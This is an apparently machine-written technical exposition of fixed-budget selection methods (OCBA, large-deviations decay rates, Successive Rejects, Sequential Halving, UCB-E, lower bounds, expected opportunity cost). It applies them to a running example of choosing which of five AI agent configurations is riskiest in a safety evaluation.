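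Small increments matter because the formula is very sensitive to the estimated gaps. After 40 runs each, the standard error of the difference between A and B is about 0.10, well above the true gap of 0.06. If the observed gap is 0.01, the formula makes B's weight 36 times too large. An evaluator who then allocated all the remaining runs at once would give nearly all of them to A and B, even if C had looked poor only by chance.

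### How fast errors disappear

OCBA maximises an approximation to a bound, so it is unclear whether its allocation is close to the best possible. Glynn and Juneja (2004), in *A Large Deviations Perspective on Ordinal Optimization*, gave OCBA a firmer foundation by deriving how fast the probability of a wrong selection falls when each candidate gets a fixed share αᵢ of n runs. For large n, that probability falls roughly as e^(−nG), where G is the error decay rate.

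The probability of a wrong selection is at least the largest pairwise error and at most k − 1 times that error. Multiplying by a constant doesn't change an exponential rate, so the overall rate G equals the slowest pairwise rate. Adding runs to any other comparison doesn't increase G.

For a single pair, the calculation begins with each candidate's rate function:

Iᵢ(x) = max over θ of [θx − ln E(e^(θX))]

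The chance that the average of Nᵢ runs lands near x falls like e^(−NᵢIᵢ(x)). The function is zero at the true value and rises as x moves away from it. A rival overtakes the leader when the two averages meet, and the likeliest meeting point dominates all the others, so

Gᵢ = min over x of [α_b I_b(x) + αᵢ Iᵢ(x)]

This holds for normal, yes-or-no and many other outcomes. In the normal case Iᵢ(x) = (x − μᵢ)²/(2σᵢ²), and the minimum is

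Gᵢ = dᵢ² / (2(σ_b²/α_b + σᵢ²/αᵢ))

With equal shares in the running example, the sample averages of A and B are most likely to meet at about 0.268, and the error decay rate for that pair is 0.00092 per run. Once the budget is large, each additional 1,000 runs would multiply the error probability by about 0.4. Under OCBA's shares, the rate is 0.00194 per run and the multiplier is about 0.14.

The allocation with the fastest decay satisfies two conditions, which Chen and Ryzhov (2019), in *Balancing Optimal Large Deviations in Ranking and Selection*, call total balance and individual balance. For normal outcomes, total balance is

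(α_b/σ_b)² = Σᵢ (αᵢ/σᵢ)²

and individual balance requires Gᵢ to be the same for every rival. Total balance is OCBA's square-root rule exactly. Individual balance turns into OCBA's rule for the rivals once the leader's term σ_b²/α_b is dropped from each Gᵢ.

Only someone who already knew the true values could solve both conditions. This hypothetical person is called the static oracle, "static" because the allocation is fixed before the first run. *Tractable Sampling Strategies for Ordinal Optimization* (Shin, Broadie and Zeevi) and many other papers use such an oracle as a benchmark for practical methods. However, *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (Goldberger, 2026) proves that with three or more candidates, no algorithm can match the oracle's decay rate on every problem.

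With two candidates and normally distributed outputs, the best allocation is proportional to the standard deviations, and Wu and Zhou show that equal allocation always achieves at least half of the best allocation's decay rate. For A and B alone, whose standard deviations are 0.46 and 0.43, equal allocation achieves 99.9% of that rate, so knowing the variances barely helps. OCBA helps in the example because it moves runs from the distant rivals to the close one.

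### The best rate is not the best allocation

For the running example, the normal-case oracle allocation is about 471, 430, 81, 14 and 3 runs. It gives B more runs than OCBA does because OCBA leaves out A's noise, which makes up half the noise in the comparison with B but only about a quarter in the comparison with C.

| Allocation | A | B | C | D | E | Decay rate per 1,000 runs | Summed errors (normal) | Summed errors (binomial) |
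|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0.92 | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| OCBA | 449 | 395 | 125 | 25 | 6 | 1.94 | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| Static oracle, normal case | 471 | 430 | 81 | 14 | 3 | 2.07 | 8.9% | 21% |
| OCBA adjusted by hand | 420 | 365 | 145 | 45 | 25 | 1.80 | 3.6% | 3.8% |

The decay rates in the table assume normal outcomes. By that measure, OCBA achieves about 94% of the oracle's rate, and the hand-adjusted allocation looks worse than either. At 1,000 runs, the order is nearly reversed. The oracle allocation brings all four pairwise errors to about 2% each, because individual balance requires only equal exponents. OCBA gives slightly more runs to the distant rivals, which makes most of their errors much smaller. Even if outcomes were exactly normal, the oracle allocation would overtake OCBA only at around 10,000 runs, when both error probabilities are below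 one in a billion. With yes-or-no outcomes, three runs of E are far too few, because a single completion puts E at 0.33, and E outranks A about 13% of the time.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2018) found the same thing in a more standard test in *A Review of Static and Dynamic Optimization for Ranking and Selection*. They simulated ten candidates with true values one unit apart and a standard deviation of 6. The oracle's allocation, calculated from the true values, did worse than equal allocation until the budget reached about 400 runs. A sequential method that aimed for the same proportions, but estimated them after first running each candidate ten times, did best at every budget up to the maximum of 500. Unlike the oracle's allocation, it could respond to earlier results, for example by running a candidate again after an unlucky start. An evaluator should probably use the oracle's proportions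 as a rough guide for later runs, and never as a plan for a small budget.

The normal formula can also get the proportions wrong. Glynn and Juneja give an example with yes-or-no outcomes in which one candidate has a true probability of 0.92, two have 0.99, and the goal is to find the lowest. The normal formula assigns 66% of the runs to the lowest candidate, while the exact rate function assigns it 49%. The two methods agree almost exactly when the probabilities are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. Averaging the runs in batches and treating each average as one normal observation, a common remedy for non-normal outcomes, doesn't correct the error. Batching multiplies every rate function by the same number, so the optimal shares don't change.

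### What goes wrong with estimates

A small first batch can permanently exclude the top candidate from further runs. Suppose an evaluator first gives each of the five configurations 10 runs. A, whose true probability of completing the task is 0.30, fails all 10 runs 2.8% of the time. Its sample variance is then zero, so if at least one rival has completed the task and taken the lead, A gets no further runs, as in Rinott's procedure. The error probability therefore cannot fall below about 2.8%, however large the budget. The minimum is 17% with a first batch of 5 and about 0.1% with a first batch of 20.

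Normal outcomes never give a sample variance of exactly zero, but they can give a very small one. Wu and Zhou prove that this alone destroys the exponential decay. In their scenario, a rival leads after the first batch while every other candidate has a tiny sample variance. The algorithm then spends all its remaining runs on the false leader, and the estimates that caused the mistake never get an update. For this to last through T runs, the sample standard deviations must be of order 1/T, and the chance of that falls only as a power of T. The probability of a wrong selection is therefore at least

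C × T^(−(k−1)(N₀−1))

for some constant C. Any such power eventually exceeds any decaying exponential, so equal allocation must win in the end.

With five candidates and a first batch of 10, the power is 36. As Wu and Zhou point out, equal allocation may overtake OCBA only when the error probability is already very close to zero, and many experiments show OCBA performing much better at practical budgets. Their theorem is therefore mainly a theoretical concern for normal outcomes, but the version of the problem with yes-or-no outcomes can affect results at any budget.

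The theorem shows that an algorithm can fall short of the optimal decay rate even if its shares converge to the optimal ones, as OCBA's do. Many people had assumed otherwise. Wu and Zhou also give a simpler counterexample with two candidates, in which the evaluator chooses the candidate for each run by tossing a coin weighted with the optimal shares. The shares converge to the weights, but if the first candidate's weight is p, the probability that it is never chosen in T tosses is (1 − p)^T. The decay rate therefore cannot exceed −ln(1 − p), even if the two candidates are so far apart that a few runs of each should be enough to tell which is riskier.

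Wu and Zhou fix this by making the first batch a fixed fraction of the budget. Every candidate's estimates then improve as the budget grows, and the error again decays exponentially. In the running example, a first batch of 40 runs per configuration uses 4% of the budget on each. D and E together get only 49 more runs than the OCBA formula would give them. The larger batch also reduces A's chance of recording no completions to less than one in a million and avoids the problem with six runs of E.

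Estimating the decay rate is harder. Glynn and Juneja (2011), in *Ordinal optimization*, argue that practical methods have to estimate the rate functions from the same runs that they are allocating. If the true rate were G, about ln(1/α)/G runs would bring the error probability down to α. But Glynn and Juneja's later result about outcomes with no upper limit means that no procedure that uses an estimate of G to choose the number of runs can guarantee this error probability for all light-tailed distributions. An evaluator who uses OCBA should therefore report the allocation and the results, and not claim a confidence level derived from an estimated rate.

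### Balancing instead of solving

The oracle's equations are awkward to solve again after every batch. Chen and Ryzhov avoid solving them. Their method, Balancing Optimal Large Deviations (BOLD), only checks which side of each equation is too small and assigns the next run accordingly. For normal outcomes, it compares

(N_b/σ_b)² with Σᵢ (Nᵢ/σᵢ)²

where b is now the candidate with the highest average so far. If the left side is smaller, the leader gets the next run. Otherwise the run goes to the rival with the smallest value of

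d̂ᵢ² / (σ_b²/N_b + σᵢ²/Nᵢ)

where d̂ᵢ is the observed gap. If the variances are unknown, the evaluator plugs in estimates.

Suppose the evaluator starts with 40 runs of each configuration and the estimates equal the true values. The right side is then about 67,600 and the left side 7,600, so A gets the next 80 runs, which brings it to 120, and then B gets one. In practice the estimates will be off, and about a quarter of the time B would be ahead of A after the first 40 runs of each. B would then get the extra runs until A overtook it. If the two are tied, which happens about 8% of the time, BOLD picks the one with fewer runs.

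Shin and colleagues had earlier proposed the same rule for normal outcomes. Chen and Ryzhov proved that its budget shares converge to the optimal ones for a wide range of distributions, provided the evaluator knows which family the outcomes belong to. They note that this convergence doesn't guarantee the oracle's error decay rate. BOLD has no settings to tune, unlike "top-two" methods, which require the user to choose in advance how often to run the leader.

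### When the variance is unknown too

The normal-case formulas treat an estimated variance as if it were the true one. Du, Ryzhov and Gao (2025), in *Optimal Simulation Budget Allocation Under Unknown Sampling Variance*, worked out what changes when the evaluator admits to not knowing it. They study the posterior probability of correct selection, which is the probability, given the data and a prior belief, that the apparent leader really is the top candidate. When the variances are known, the chance of being wrong decays at the same rate as in Glynn and Juneja's analysis. When they are unknown, the rate for rival i becomes

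Vᵢ = min over x of [(αᵢ/2) ln(1 + (μᵢ − x)²/σᵢ²) + (α_b/2) ln(1 + (μ_b − x)²/σ_b²)]

The known-variance formula is the same, except that (μᵢ − x)²/σᵢ² replaces ln(1 + (μᵢ − x)²/σᵢ²). The logarithm grows much more slowly, because a true value far from the observed average is less implausible if the variance might be larger than estimated.

This matters more when the gap is large relative to the noise. For two candidates with equal shares and a standard deviation of 1, the rate falls only from 0.0313 to 0.0303 if their true values are 0.5 apart, but from 12.5 to 1.15 if they are 10 apart. The usual formula therefore exaggerates how quickly a distant rival can be ruled out, and gives that rival too few runs.

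The logarithms also make the problem harder to solve. In the example with a gap of 10, let the rival's value be 0 and the leader's 10. The minimising x jumps from near 0.1 to near 9.9 as the rival goes from slightly more runs than the leader to slightly fewer, so the usual calculus for finding the optimum fails. Du and colleagues proved without it that a unique optimal allocation still exists, and they used the balancing idea to build a sequential procedure whose shares converge to that allocation. The procedure needs neither tuning nor a rule that forces extra runs of neglected candidates.

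The issue doesn't arise in this form for yes-or-no outcomes, because the probability p determines the variance, p(1 − p). It matters most for graded scores with little noise, such as a rubric on which one agent configuration nearly always scores about 20 and another about 80.

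## Elimination algorithms and the limits of adaptive sampling

OCBA relies on estimated gaps and variances, so an unlucky first batch can skew its sampling for the rest of the budget. Machine-learning researchers developed simpler fixed-budget algorithms that test the remaining candidates equally often, drop the weakest and repeat, on a schedule set in advance. Their error bounds hold at any budget, whereas OCBA's justification is asymptotic. In 2026, researchers proved that no adaptive rule is best on every problem.

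### Dropping candidates on a timetable

Successive Rejects, which Audibert, Bubeck and Munos proposed in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2010), divides a budget of T runs into k − 1 phases. At the end of each phase it drops the candidate with the lowest average so far. By the end of phase j, every remaining candidate has had

nⱼ = (T − k) / (c(k + 1 − j)) runs, where c = 1/2 + (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k)

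rounded up. With five configurations c is about 1.78, so a budget of 1,000 gives cumulative totals of 112, 140, 186 and 279 runs. The first configuration to go has had 112 runs and the last two have had 279 each.

Sequential Halving, from Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, drops about half the candidates at a time. It splits the budget equally among ⌈log₂ k⌉ rounds, where the brackets mean rounding up, and splits each round's runs equally among the remaining candidates. With five configurations there are three rounds:

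1. Run all five 66 times each and keep the best three.
2. Run those three another 111 times each and keep the best two.
3. Run those two another 166 times each and pick the one with the higher average.

This uses 995 runs, and the last two configurations can share the remaining five runs. If the configurations drop out in their true order, A and B get 343 runs each, C gets 177, and D and E get 66 each. This is fairly close to the hand-adjusted OCBA allocation, although the algorithm does not estimate gaps or variances.

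The table compares the methods on the running example, using normal approximations for the two elimination algorithms. Their decay rates come from the most likely way for A to lose, which is to finish behind B in the last round. For Successive Rejects, the rate agrees with a bound in *On Best-Arm Identification with a Fixed Budget in Non-Parametric Multi-Armed Bandits* (Barrier, Garivier and Stoltz, 2022). That paper replaces the squared gaps in the original analysis with a measure of how unlikely it is for two candidates' averages to meet.

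| Method | Typical runs of A, B, C, D, E | Decay rate per 1,000 runs | Chance of a wrong pick at 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 200, 200, 200, 200, 200 | 0.92 | about 9% |
| Successive Rejects | 279, 279, 186, 140, 112 | 1.29 | about 6% |
| Sequential Halving | 343, 343, 177, 66, 66 | 1.58 | 4–5% |
| OCBA formula with the true values | 449, 395, 125, 25, 6 | 1.94 | about 7% |

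OCBA has the fastest decay rate of the four, but Sequential Halving makes fewer mistakes at this budget because it runs every configuration 66 times before eliminating any, so none is judged on only six runs. The chance that A fails all 66 is less than one in a billion, compared with a 2.8% chance that it fails all 10 runs in an OCBA first batch.

Fixed rounds also suit AI evaluation, where many runs usually happen in parallel, because the algorithm looks at the results only when a round ends and so all the runs within a round can go at once. If the hardware processes runs in fixed-size batches, however, one batch may span two rounds. Koyamada, Nishimori and Ishii (2024), in *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation*, solve this by finishing one candidate's runs before starting the next one's. When a batch crosses into a new round, the algorithm promotes only from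 among the candidates that have already completed their runs. Koyamada and colleagues proved that the final pick is identical to that of ordinary Sequential Halving, provided there are at least 4⌈log₂ k⌉ batches for k candidates and enough runs to test every candidate in the first round. Five configurations require at least 12 batches, so 20 batches of 50 runs would be enough.

Splitting a round's runs equally makes less sense when some candidates are much noisier than others. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) presents two versions of Sequential Halving that adapt to unequal noise. One requires known variances, and the other uses cautious upper estimates of them. Neither would help much in the running example, because A, B and C have similar variances.

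### What the error bounds guarantee

The bound for Successive Rejects depends on a single measure of difficulty. Number the candidates from the highest true value down, and let Δᵢ be the gap between candidate i and the top one. The measure is

H₂ = the largest value of i/Δᵢ², for i from 2 to k

In the running example, B gives 2/0.06² ≈ 556, C gives 300, D about 123 and E 80, so H₂ is about 556. Separating two candidates takes a number of runs proportional to 1/Δ², and i candidates remain when the algorithm has to separate the i-th candidate from the top one. H₂ therefore reflects the stage of elimination that needs the most runs.

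Audibert and colleagues proved that for any outcomes between 0 and 1,

probability of a wrong pick ≤ (k(k − 1)/2) × exp(−(T − k)/(cH₂))

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. After m runs of each candidate, a rival with true gap Δ has an average at least as high as the top candidate's with probability at most exp(−mΔ²). Just before the elimination that ends phase j, only j − 1 candidates have been removed, so at least one of the j lowest-ranked remains. If the top candidate drops out in that elimination, its average is no higher than that survivor's. Summing the probabilities of this over all phases gives the bound. Sequential Halving has a similar guarantee, with an error probability that falls roughly as exp(−T/(H₂ log k)), up to constants.

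This is a stronger kind of result than OCBA's, because it holds at every budget and requires neither normal outcomes nor variance estimates. However, the bound is very loose. In the running example, the bound at 1,000 runs is 3.7, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the actual error is about 6%. The bound does not fall to 5% until about 5,250 runs.

The evaluator doesn't know H₂ either. If the top configuration is assumed to lead by at least δ, H₂ is at most k/δ², which is 1,389 when δ is 0.06. Guaranteeing a 95% PCS from the error bound would take about 13,100 runs, four times as many as Bechhofer's procedure needs under its normal approximation. An evaluator who has to state a confidence level in advance should therefore use an indifference-zone procedure. The reason to choose an elimination algorithm is its accuracy in practice.

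### The cost of not knowing the difficulty

Audibert and colleagues also proposed UCB-E, which has no timetable. ("UCB" stands for upper confidence bound.) It gives the next run to the candidate with the highest value of

X̄ᵢ + √(a/Nᵢ)

where Nᵢ is the number of runs candidate i has had. The second term favors candidates with few runs, and the constant a sets how strongly. A very large a produces equal allocation. A small one sends most runs to the leader and leaves the rivals poorly measured.

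The best guarantee requires setting a to (25/36)(T − k)/H₁, where H₁ is the sum of 1/Δᵢ² over all candidates, using the closest rival's gap for the top candidate. The error probability is then at most 2Tk × exp(−(T − k)/(18H₁)), without the factor c that slows the decay for Successive Rejects. In the running example, H₁ is about 702 and a is 0.98. If the averages matched the true values, UCB-E would settle at about 800 runs of A and 109 of B. A fixed allocation with those counts ranks B above A about 9% of the time, no better than equal allocation. Quadrupling a would bring this below 5%, so the value used in the proof is evidently too small here.

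The larger problem is that H₁ depends on the unknown gaps. Overestimating H₁ makes the parameter a too small, and a top candidate with an unlucky start may then stop getting runs, as can also happen under OCBA. Underestimating it wastes runs on weak candidates. Audibert and colleagues tried estimating H₁ as sampling proceeded. This adaptive version made fewer errors than Successive Rejects in all their experiments, including one designed to make it fail, but they could not prove a guarantee for it and doubted that one holds in general.

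Their lower bound shows that H₂ measures how hard the problem is for any algorithm. Suppose all k success probabilities lie between p and 1 − p, and an algorithm knows their values but not which candidate has which. Under some assignment of the probabilities to the candidates, its probability of error is still at least about exp(−5T/(p(1 − p)H₂)) for large T. Apart from constants, the exponent differs from the one in the upper bound for Successive Rejects only by the factor c, which grows like the logarithm of k.

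Many researchers expected a better algorithm to remove that factor. Under fixed confidence, reaching a small error level α takes a number of runs proportional to H ln(1/α), where H is the sum of 1/Δᵢ² over the rivals, even though the algorithm doesn't know H. The natural guess was that a fixed budget would allow an error of about exp(−T/H). Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, proved this guess wrong. For sufficiently large budgets and difficult enough problems, any algorithm faces at least one problem on which its error is at least

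(1/6) × exp(−400T/(H ln k))

The proof uses k problems with yes-or-no outcomes. In the first, candidate 1 has a true probability of 1/2 and every other candidate has a lower one. Each of the remaining problems changes a single candidate's probability from pᵢ to 1 − pᵢ, which makes it the highest. Even an algorithm given the full list of problems isn't told which one it faces, so it has to reserve some runs for every candidate. The problems differ in difficulty, and the factor ln k is the penalty for not knowing the difficulty in advance.

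Degenne (2023), in *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification*, reads the theorem more narrowly, as covering only algorithms that select the candidate with the highest average, and proves a related result for all algorithms. Under either reading, the theorem describes how errors scale. With five candidates, an H of 425 and 1,000 runs, the exponential in the bound is about e⁻⁵⁸⁵, so the bound does not rule out any error rate an evaluator might hope for.

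### Why no algorithm matches the static oracle everywhere

A logarithmic factor relative to H left open whether another measure of difficulty would fit better. Under fixed confidence, an exact formula gives the smallest possible average number of runs for each problem as the error level goes to zero, and a single algorithm, Track-and-Stop, achieves that minimum on every problem. Qin (2023) asked in *Open Problem*, a note first presented in 2022, whether a fixed budget has such a formula too. Two possible answers were the fixed-confidence formula and the static oracle's decay rate. Earlier work had already ruled out both for yes-or-no outcomes with many candidates. Both hold for two candidates with normal outcomes and known variances, because the best allocation then doesn't depend on the true values.

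Degenne defined a problem class as having a "complexity" if some formula limits the decay rate of every algorithm on every problem and a single algorithm reaches that limit on all of them. Degenne showed that for selecting the top candidate with normal outcomes, the only possible formula is the static oracle's rate, as long as the class of algorithms includes fixed allocations.

Degenne then proved that no complexity exists in two cases, neither of which an evaluator is likely to meet. The proof for two candidates with yes-or-no outcomes uses true probabilities of about one in a billion or less. The proof for normal outcomes with equal variances needs at least e^(80/3) candidates, or about 380 billion. Degenne conjectured that no complexity exists for small numbers of candidates above two either.

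In July 2026 Goldberger proved it for any number of candidates from three up, and for yes-or-no outcomes as well as normal ones. The idea is easiest to see with three candidates whose outcomes are normal with variance 1. Let M be a very large number, and compare three sets of true values:

| Instance | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Top candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | −1 | −M³ | 1 |
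| Swap | −√M | −1 + √M | −M³ | 2 |
| Upset | 0 | −1 | M³√M | 3 |

Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the shares of the budget that an algorithm gives the three candidates when the data look like the baseline. With a large budget, it must then pick candidate 1, or it would fail on the baseline. That pick is wrong in the swap and upset instances, so the error probability on each is at least roughly the chance that its data look like the baseline.

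For normal outcomes, that chance falls exponentially, at a rate equal to the sum over candidates of each one's share times half the square of its shift from the baseline. In the swap instance, candidates 1 and 2 each shift by √M, so the algorithm's error decays at a rate of at most (w₁ + w₂)M/2. The static oracle, designed with the knowledge that only these two matter, splits nearly all its runs between them and gets a rate of about M/2. To match it, the algorithm must use nearly the whole budget on candidates 1 and 2.

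In the upset instance, only candidate 3 shifts, by about M³√M, so the algorithm's rate is at most about w₃M⁷/2. The oracle's rate is lower than M⁷/2 because it has to divide its runs among all three candidates. Its best division gives candidate 3 about 41% and the other two 29% each, for a rate of (M⁷/2)/(1 + √2)². The algorithm can match that rate with w₃ = 1/(1 + √2)², or about 17%.

An algorithm that receives the same baseline-like data on both instances cannot distinguish them, so it must divide its budget into the same shares on both. Matching the oracle on both would therefore take 117% of the budget. Any algorithm thus needs at least 17% more runs than the oracle on at least one of the instances to reach the same small error probability.

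Each further candidate adds an instance in which that candidate comes out on top. In general, the budget needed to match the oracle everywhere is at least

1 + 1/(1 + √2)² + 1/(1 + √3)² + … + 1/(1 + √(k − 1))²

times the actual one. For five candidates this is about 1.42, so some instance needs at least 42% more runs. For 100 candidates it is about 3.5. Goldberger extends the argument to yes-or-no outcomes by shrinking all the differences until the true values lie very close together, where the calculation is nearly the same as for normal outcomes.

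The instances are extreme, since the proof lets M go to infinity, and the percentages apply only as the budget grows without limit. An evaluator with five ordinary configurations therefore won't necessarily lose 42%. In the running example, the oracle's allocation does much worse than Sequential Halving at 1,000 runs. Goldberger's result matters mainly because it shows that no rule can make comparison unnecessary.

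### Choosing a rule when none is best

Even among the simple methods, which one performs best depends on the problem. Suppose A still has a true probability of 0.30, but the other four configurations all have 0.24. With 4,000 runs, equal allocation picks the wrong configuration about 1.2% of the time. Sequential Halving drops A in the first round alone about 1.7% of the time, because three of the four equal rivals sometimes all have higher observed rates than A after 266 runs each. Its error probability also decays less than half as fast as that of equal allocation. An evaluator comparing many small variations of one system prompt could well face a problem like this.

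Equal allocation is a safe fallback in that its decay rate is at most a factor of k worse than the static oracle's. Degenne shows that this holds because every candidate gets at least 1/k of the samples the oracle would give it. In the running example the factor is 2.25. Qin also asked whether any other algorithm does at least as well as equal allocation on every problem. Goldberger reports that Imbens and colleagues found one in 2025, an elimination algorithm for three or more candidates with normal outcomes and equal variances. For two candidates with yes-or-no outcomes, no algorithm does uniformly better than equal allocation.

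Some researchers instead use a minimax rule, which minimises the worst shortfall relative to a chosen measure of difficulty. Komiyama, Tsuchiya and Honda (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Algorithms for Fixed-Budget Best Arm Identification*, derive the best achievable rate of this kind. Their algorithm that attains it is only conceptual because it would take too much computation, but they also offer a practical version that uses a neural network to choose the allocation. That version outperformed existing algorithms in their tests, though its guarantee needs an extra condition. Successive Rejects is minimax optimal up to a constant factor when H is the measure of difficulty, which is a good reason to start with it or with Sequential Halving.

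A Bayesian rule is designed to achieve a high posterior probability of correct selection, the measure Du and colleagues used. Barrier and colleagues note that this problem does have an exact complexity and that Daniel Russo found algorithms that reach it. This doesn't contradict Goldberger, because the posterior rate describes a typical sequence of results, while the ordinary error probability comes mostly from rare sequences in which early results mislead the algorithm.

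The most useful way to compare rules for an actual evaluation is to simulate them at the real budget. The evaluator writes down several plausible sets of true probabilities, perhaps based on earlier models, and runs each rule on simulated outcomes. Repeating a 1,000-run evaluation 10,000 times takes ten million random draws, which a laptop can do in seconds. The sets should include one in which the top two configurations are nearly equal, one in which several configurations are tied just behind the riskiest, and one in which the harmful behavior is rare. A rule that does slightly worse on the easy sets but much better on the hard ones is probably the one to use. The evaluator should choose the rule before the real runs begin, because choosing it after seeing the results would make its simulated error rate meaningless.

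## Counting mistakes or counting their cost

Every comparison of rules so far has counted wrong picks. Under PCS, all wrong picks count equally, whether the evaluator picks B, whose true probability is 0.06 below A's, or E, whose true probability is 0.25 below A's. Expected opportunity cost (EOC) weights each wrong pick by this gap. *The Opportunity Cost and OCBA Selection Procedures in Ordinal Optimization*, by He, Chick and Chen, illustrates the difference with money: being wrong 99% of the time at $1 a mistake costs $0.99 on average, while being wrong 1% of the time at $1,000 a mistake costs $10.

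### Both measures in the running example

With 200 runs of each configuration, B has an 8.8% chance of outranking A, C has a 1.0% chance, and D and E have almost none. Weighting these chances by the gaps gives

0.088 × 0.06 + 0.010 × 0.10 ≈ 0.0063

This slightly overstates the EOC, because B and C sometimes both outrank A and the evaluator can pick only one of them. On average, then, the selected configuration is about 0.6 percentage points less risky than A. The same calculation for two other allocations, with binomial error probabilities, changes their order:

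| Allocation (A, B, C, D, E) | Summed errors | EOC |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (200 each) | 9.8% | 0.6 points |
| OCBA formula (449, 395, 125, 25, 6) | 7.4% | 1.2 points |
| OCBA adjusted by hand (420, 365, 145, 45, 25) | 3.8% | 0.3 points |

The OCBA formula makes fewer mistakes than equal allocation, but the total loss from its mistakes is about twice as large. Two thirds of that loss comes from E, which outranks A about 3% of the time after only six runs.

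EOC also avoids the problem with near-ties that forced Bechhofer to introduce δ. As a gap shrinks, the chance of a wrong pick rises towards one half, but the cost of that pick falls to zero. If s is the standard error of the difference between two averages, a rival with gap d contributes at most d × Φ(−d/s) to the EOC. Chick and colleagues show that this product is largest when d is about 0.75s. The error probability is then 23% and the product is 0.17s. With 200 runs each and the variance bound of 0.25, s is 0.05, so each rival contributes at most 0.0085 and the four together at most 0.034. The evaluator can therefore state before testing that the EOC will be at most 3.4 points, whatever the true values are. (This relies on the normal approximation.)

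In 2005, Stephen Chick and Yaozhong Wu published a two-stage procedure that gives a similar guarantee when the variances are unknown. Like Rinott's, it sets each candidate's number of runs in proportion to its sample variance, but it chooses the multiplier to keep the EOC below a stated limit.

### How much the allocation changes

To minimise EOC instead of errors, the evaluator can repeat the OCBA derivation with each rival's error probability multiplied by its gap. The square-root rule for the leader stays the same. The value of an extra run of a rival is now multiplied by dᵢ, which moves runs from close rivals to distant ones. Minimising the sums numerically for 1,000 runs, under the normal approximation, gives these allocations:

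| Quantity to minimise | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 433 | 364 | 153 | 39 | 11 |
| Errors weighted by gap | 424 | 343 | 173 | 47 | 13 |
| Errors weighted by squared gap | 417 | 319 | 193 | 55 | 16 |

Switching from errors to EOC moves only 30 of the 1,000 runs. It lowers the EOC from 0.24 to 0.23 points and raises the summed errors from 3.4% to 3.5%.

The difference shrinks further as the budget grows. In the example, the EOC is always between 0.06 and 0.25 times the probability of a wrong pick, so both fall at the same exponential rate. Weighting E's error by 0.25 and B's by 0.06 changes their relative importance by a factor of 4.2, which amounts to adding ln 4.2 ≈ 1.4 to an exponent. That exponent is about 2 at 1,000 runs and about 200 at 100,000 runs, where an extra 1.4 hardly matters. Gao, Chen and Shi (*A new budget allocation framework for the expected opportunity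 cost*, 2017) proved that the two allocation problems are asymptotically equivalent, and suggested that this partly explains why procedures built for either objective perform so similarly.

Li and Gao (2022), in *Convergence Rate Analysis for Optimal Computing Budget Allocation Algorithms*, derived the same decay rate for both measures under two sequential OCBA algorithms with known variances. They call the rate optimal, but Goldberger's theorem implies that no algorithm can match the static oracle on every problem with three or more candidates. Their formula is therefore better read as the rate for the budget shares the algorithms typically settle into.

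### Costs the evaluator has to estimate

The weights above use the true gaps, but in practice the evaluator has only estimates. The loss from a wrong pick is the amount by which a rival's true value exceeds the apparent leader's. In *New Two-Stage and Sequential Procedures for Selecting the Best Simulated System*, Chick and Inoue (2001) developed procedures that reduce either the expected loss or the probability of a wrong pick. The first kind is called LL, for "linear loss", and the second 0-1. Both allow candidates to differ in variance and in cost per run.

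When runs cost the same, both procedures aim to make each candidate's total number of runs proportional to σᵢ√γᵢ. If the variances are known, the weights for a rival are

γᵢ = φ(dᵢ/sᵢ)/sᵢ for LL, and γᵢ = φ(dᵢ/sᵢ) × dᵢ/sᵢ³ for 0-1

where dᵢ is now the observed gap. The leader's γ is the sum of the rivals' values, which reproduces the square-root rule.

Suppose one rival trails the leader by 10 points with a standard error of 5, and another trails by 20 points with a standard error of 10. Each has a 2.3% chance of actually being riskier than the leader. But the second rival's true value is less certain, so if it is riskier, it is probably riskier by more. Its expected cost is 0.085 points, twice the first rival's 0.042. This is useful for a safety evaluator, because an unexpectedly high risk could go unnoticed in a barely tested configuration.

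The formulas also differ when two candidates have the same observed average. The tied rival's 0-1 weight is then zero, because slightly more precision would still leave each candidate equally likely to be the riskier one. Its LL weight stays positive, because either candidate could still be much riskier than the other.

He and colleagues applied the same idea to OCBA. After a first batch, their procedure, OCBA-EOC, calculates how much a few more runs of each candidate would reduce the expected cost, and tests the candidate with the largest reduction. In one of their tests, ten candidates had true values one unit apart and a standard deviation of 6:

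| Procedure | Runs to reach 99% PCS | Runs to reach an EOC of 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 3,930 | 3,420 |
| 0-1 | 1,280 | 1,180 |
| OCBA | 990 | 990 |
| OCBA-EOC | 1,060 | 930 |
| LL | 1,020 | 910 |

OCBA needs slightly fewer runs when the goal is PCS, and the cost-based procedures need slightly fewer when the goal is EOC. All three need less than a third as many runs as equal allocation. In a second test, where variances rose steeply from candidate to candidate, OCBA-EOC also needed fewer runs than OCBA to reach 99% PCS (1,920 against 2,150).

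These procedures assume normally distributed outcomes. *An Optimal Opportunity Cost Selection Procedure for a Fixed Number of Designs* (Gao and Shi, 2014) replaces that assumption with the general rate functions of Glynn and Juneja. Gao and Shi tested their procedure on finding the lowest success probability among ten candidates with yes-or-no outcomes and probabilities from 0.20 to 0.65. It had a lower EOC than LL and OCBA-EOC, and equal allocation did worst.

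Another family of methods looks only one step ahead. One of these, expected improvement, gives the next run to the candidate with the largest expected gain over the best current estimate. Ryzhov (2015), in *Expected Improvement Is Equivalent to OCBA*, showed that for normal outcomes with known variances, expected improvement eventually divides runs among the rivals in OCBA's proportions, σᵢ²/dᵢ². The title overstates the result because the leader's share of the budget approaches 100%. Every rival's share therefore goes to zero, which drives the error decay rate to zero as well.

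A variant called the knowledge gradient allocates each run according to how much it is likely to raise the highest estimate. As runs accumulate, each candidate's share becomes proportional to σᵢ/dᵢ, where the leader's dᵢ is its gap to its closest rival. In the running example, this gives about 356, 332, 187, 84 and 41 runs, a more even allocation than OCBA's.

### A large comparison of procedures

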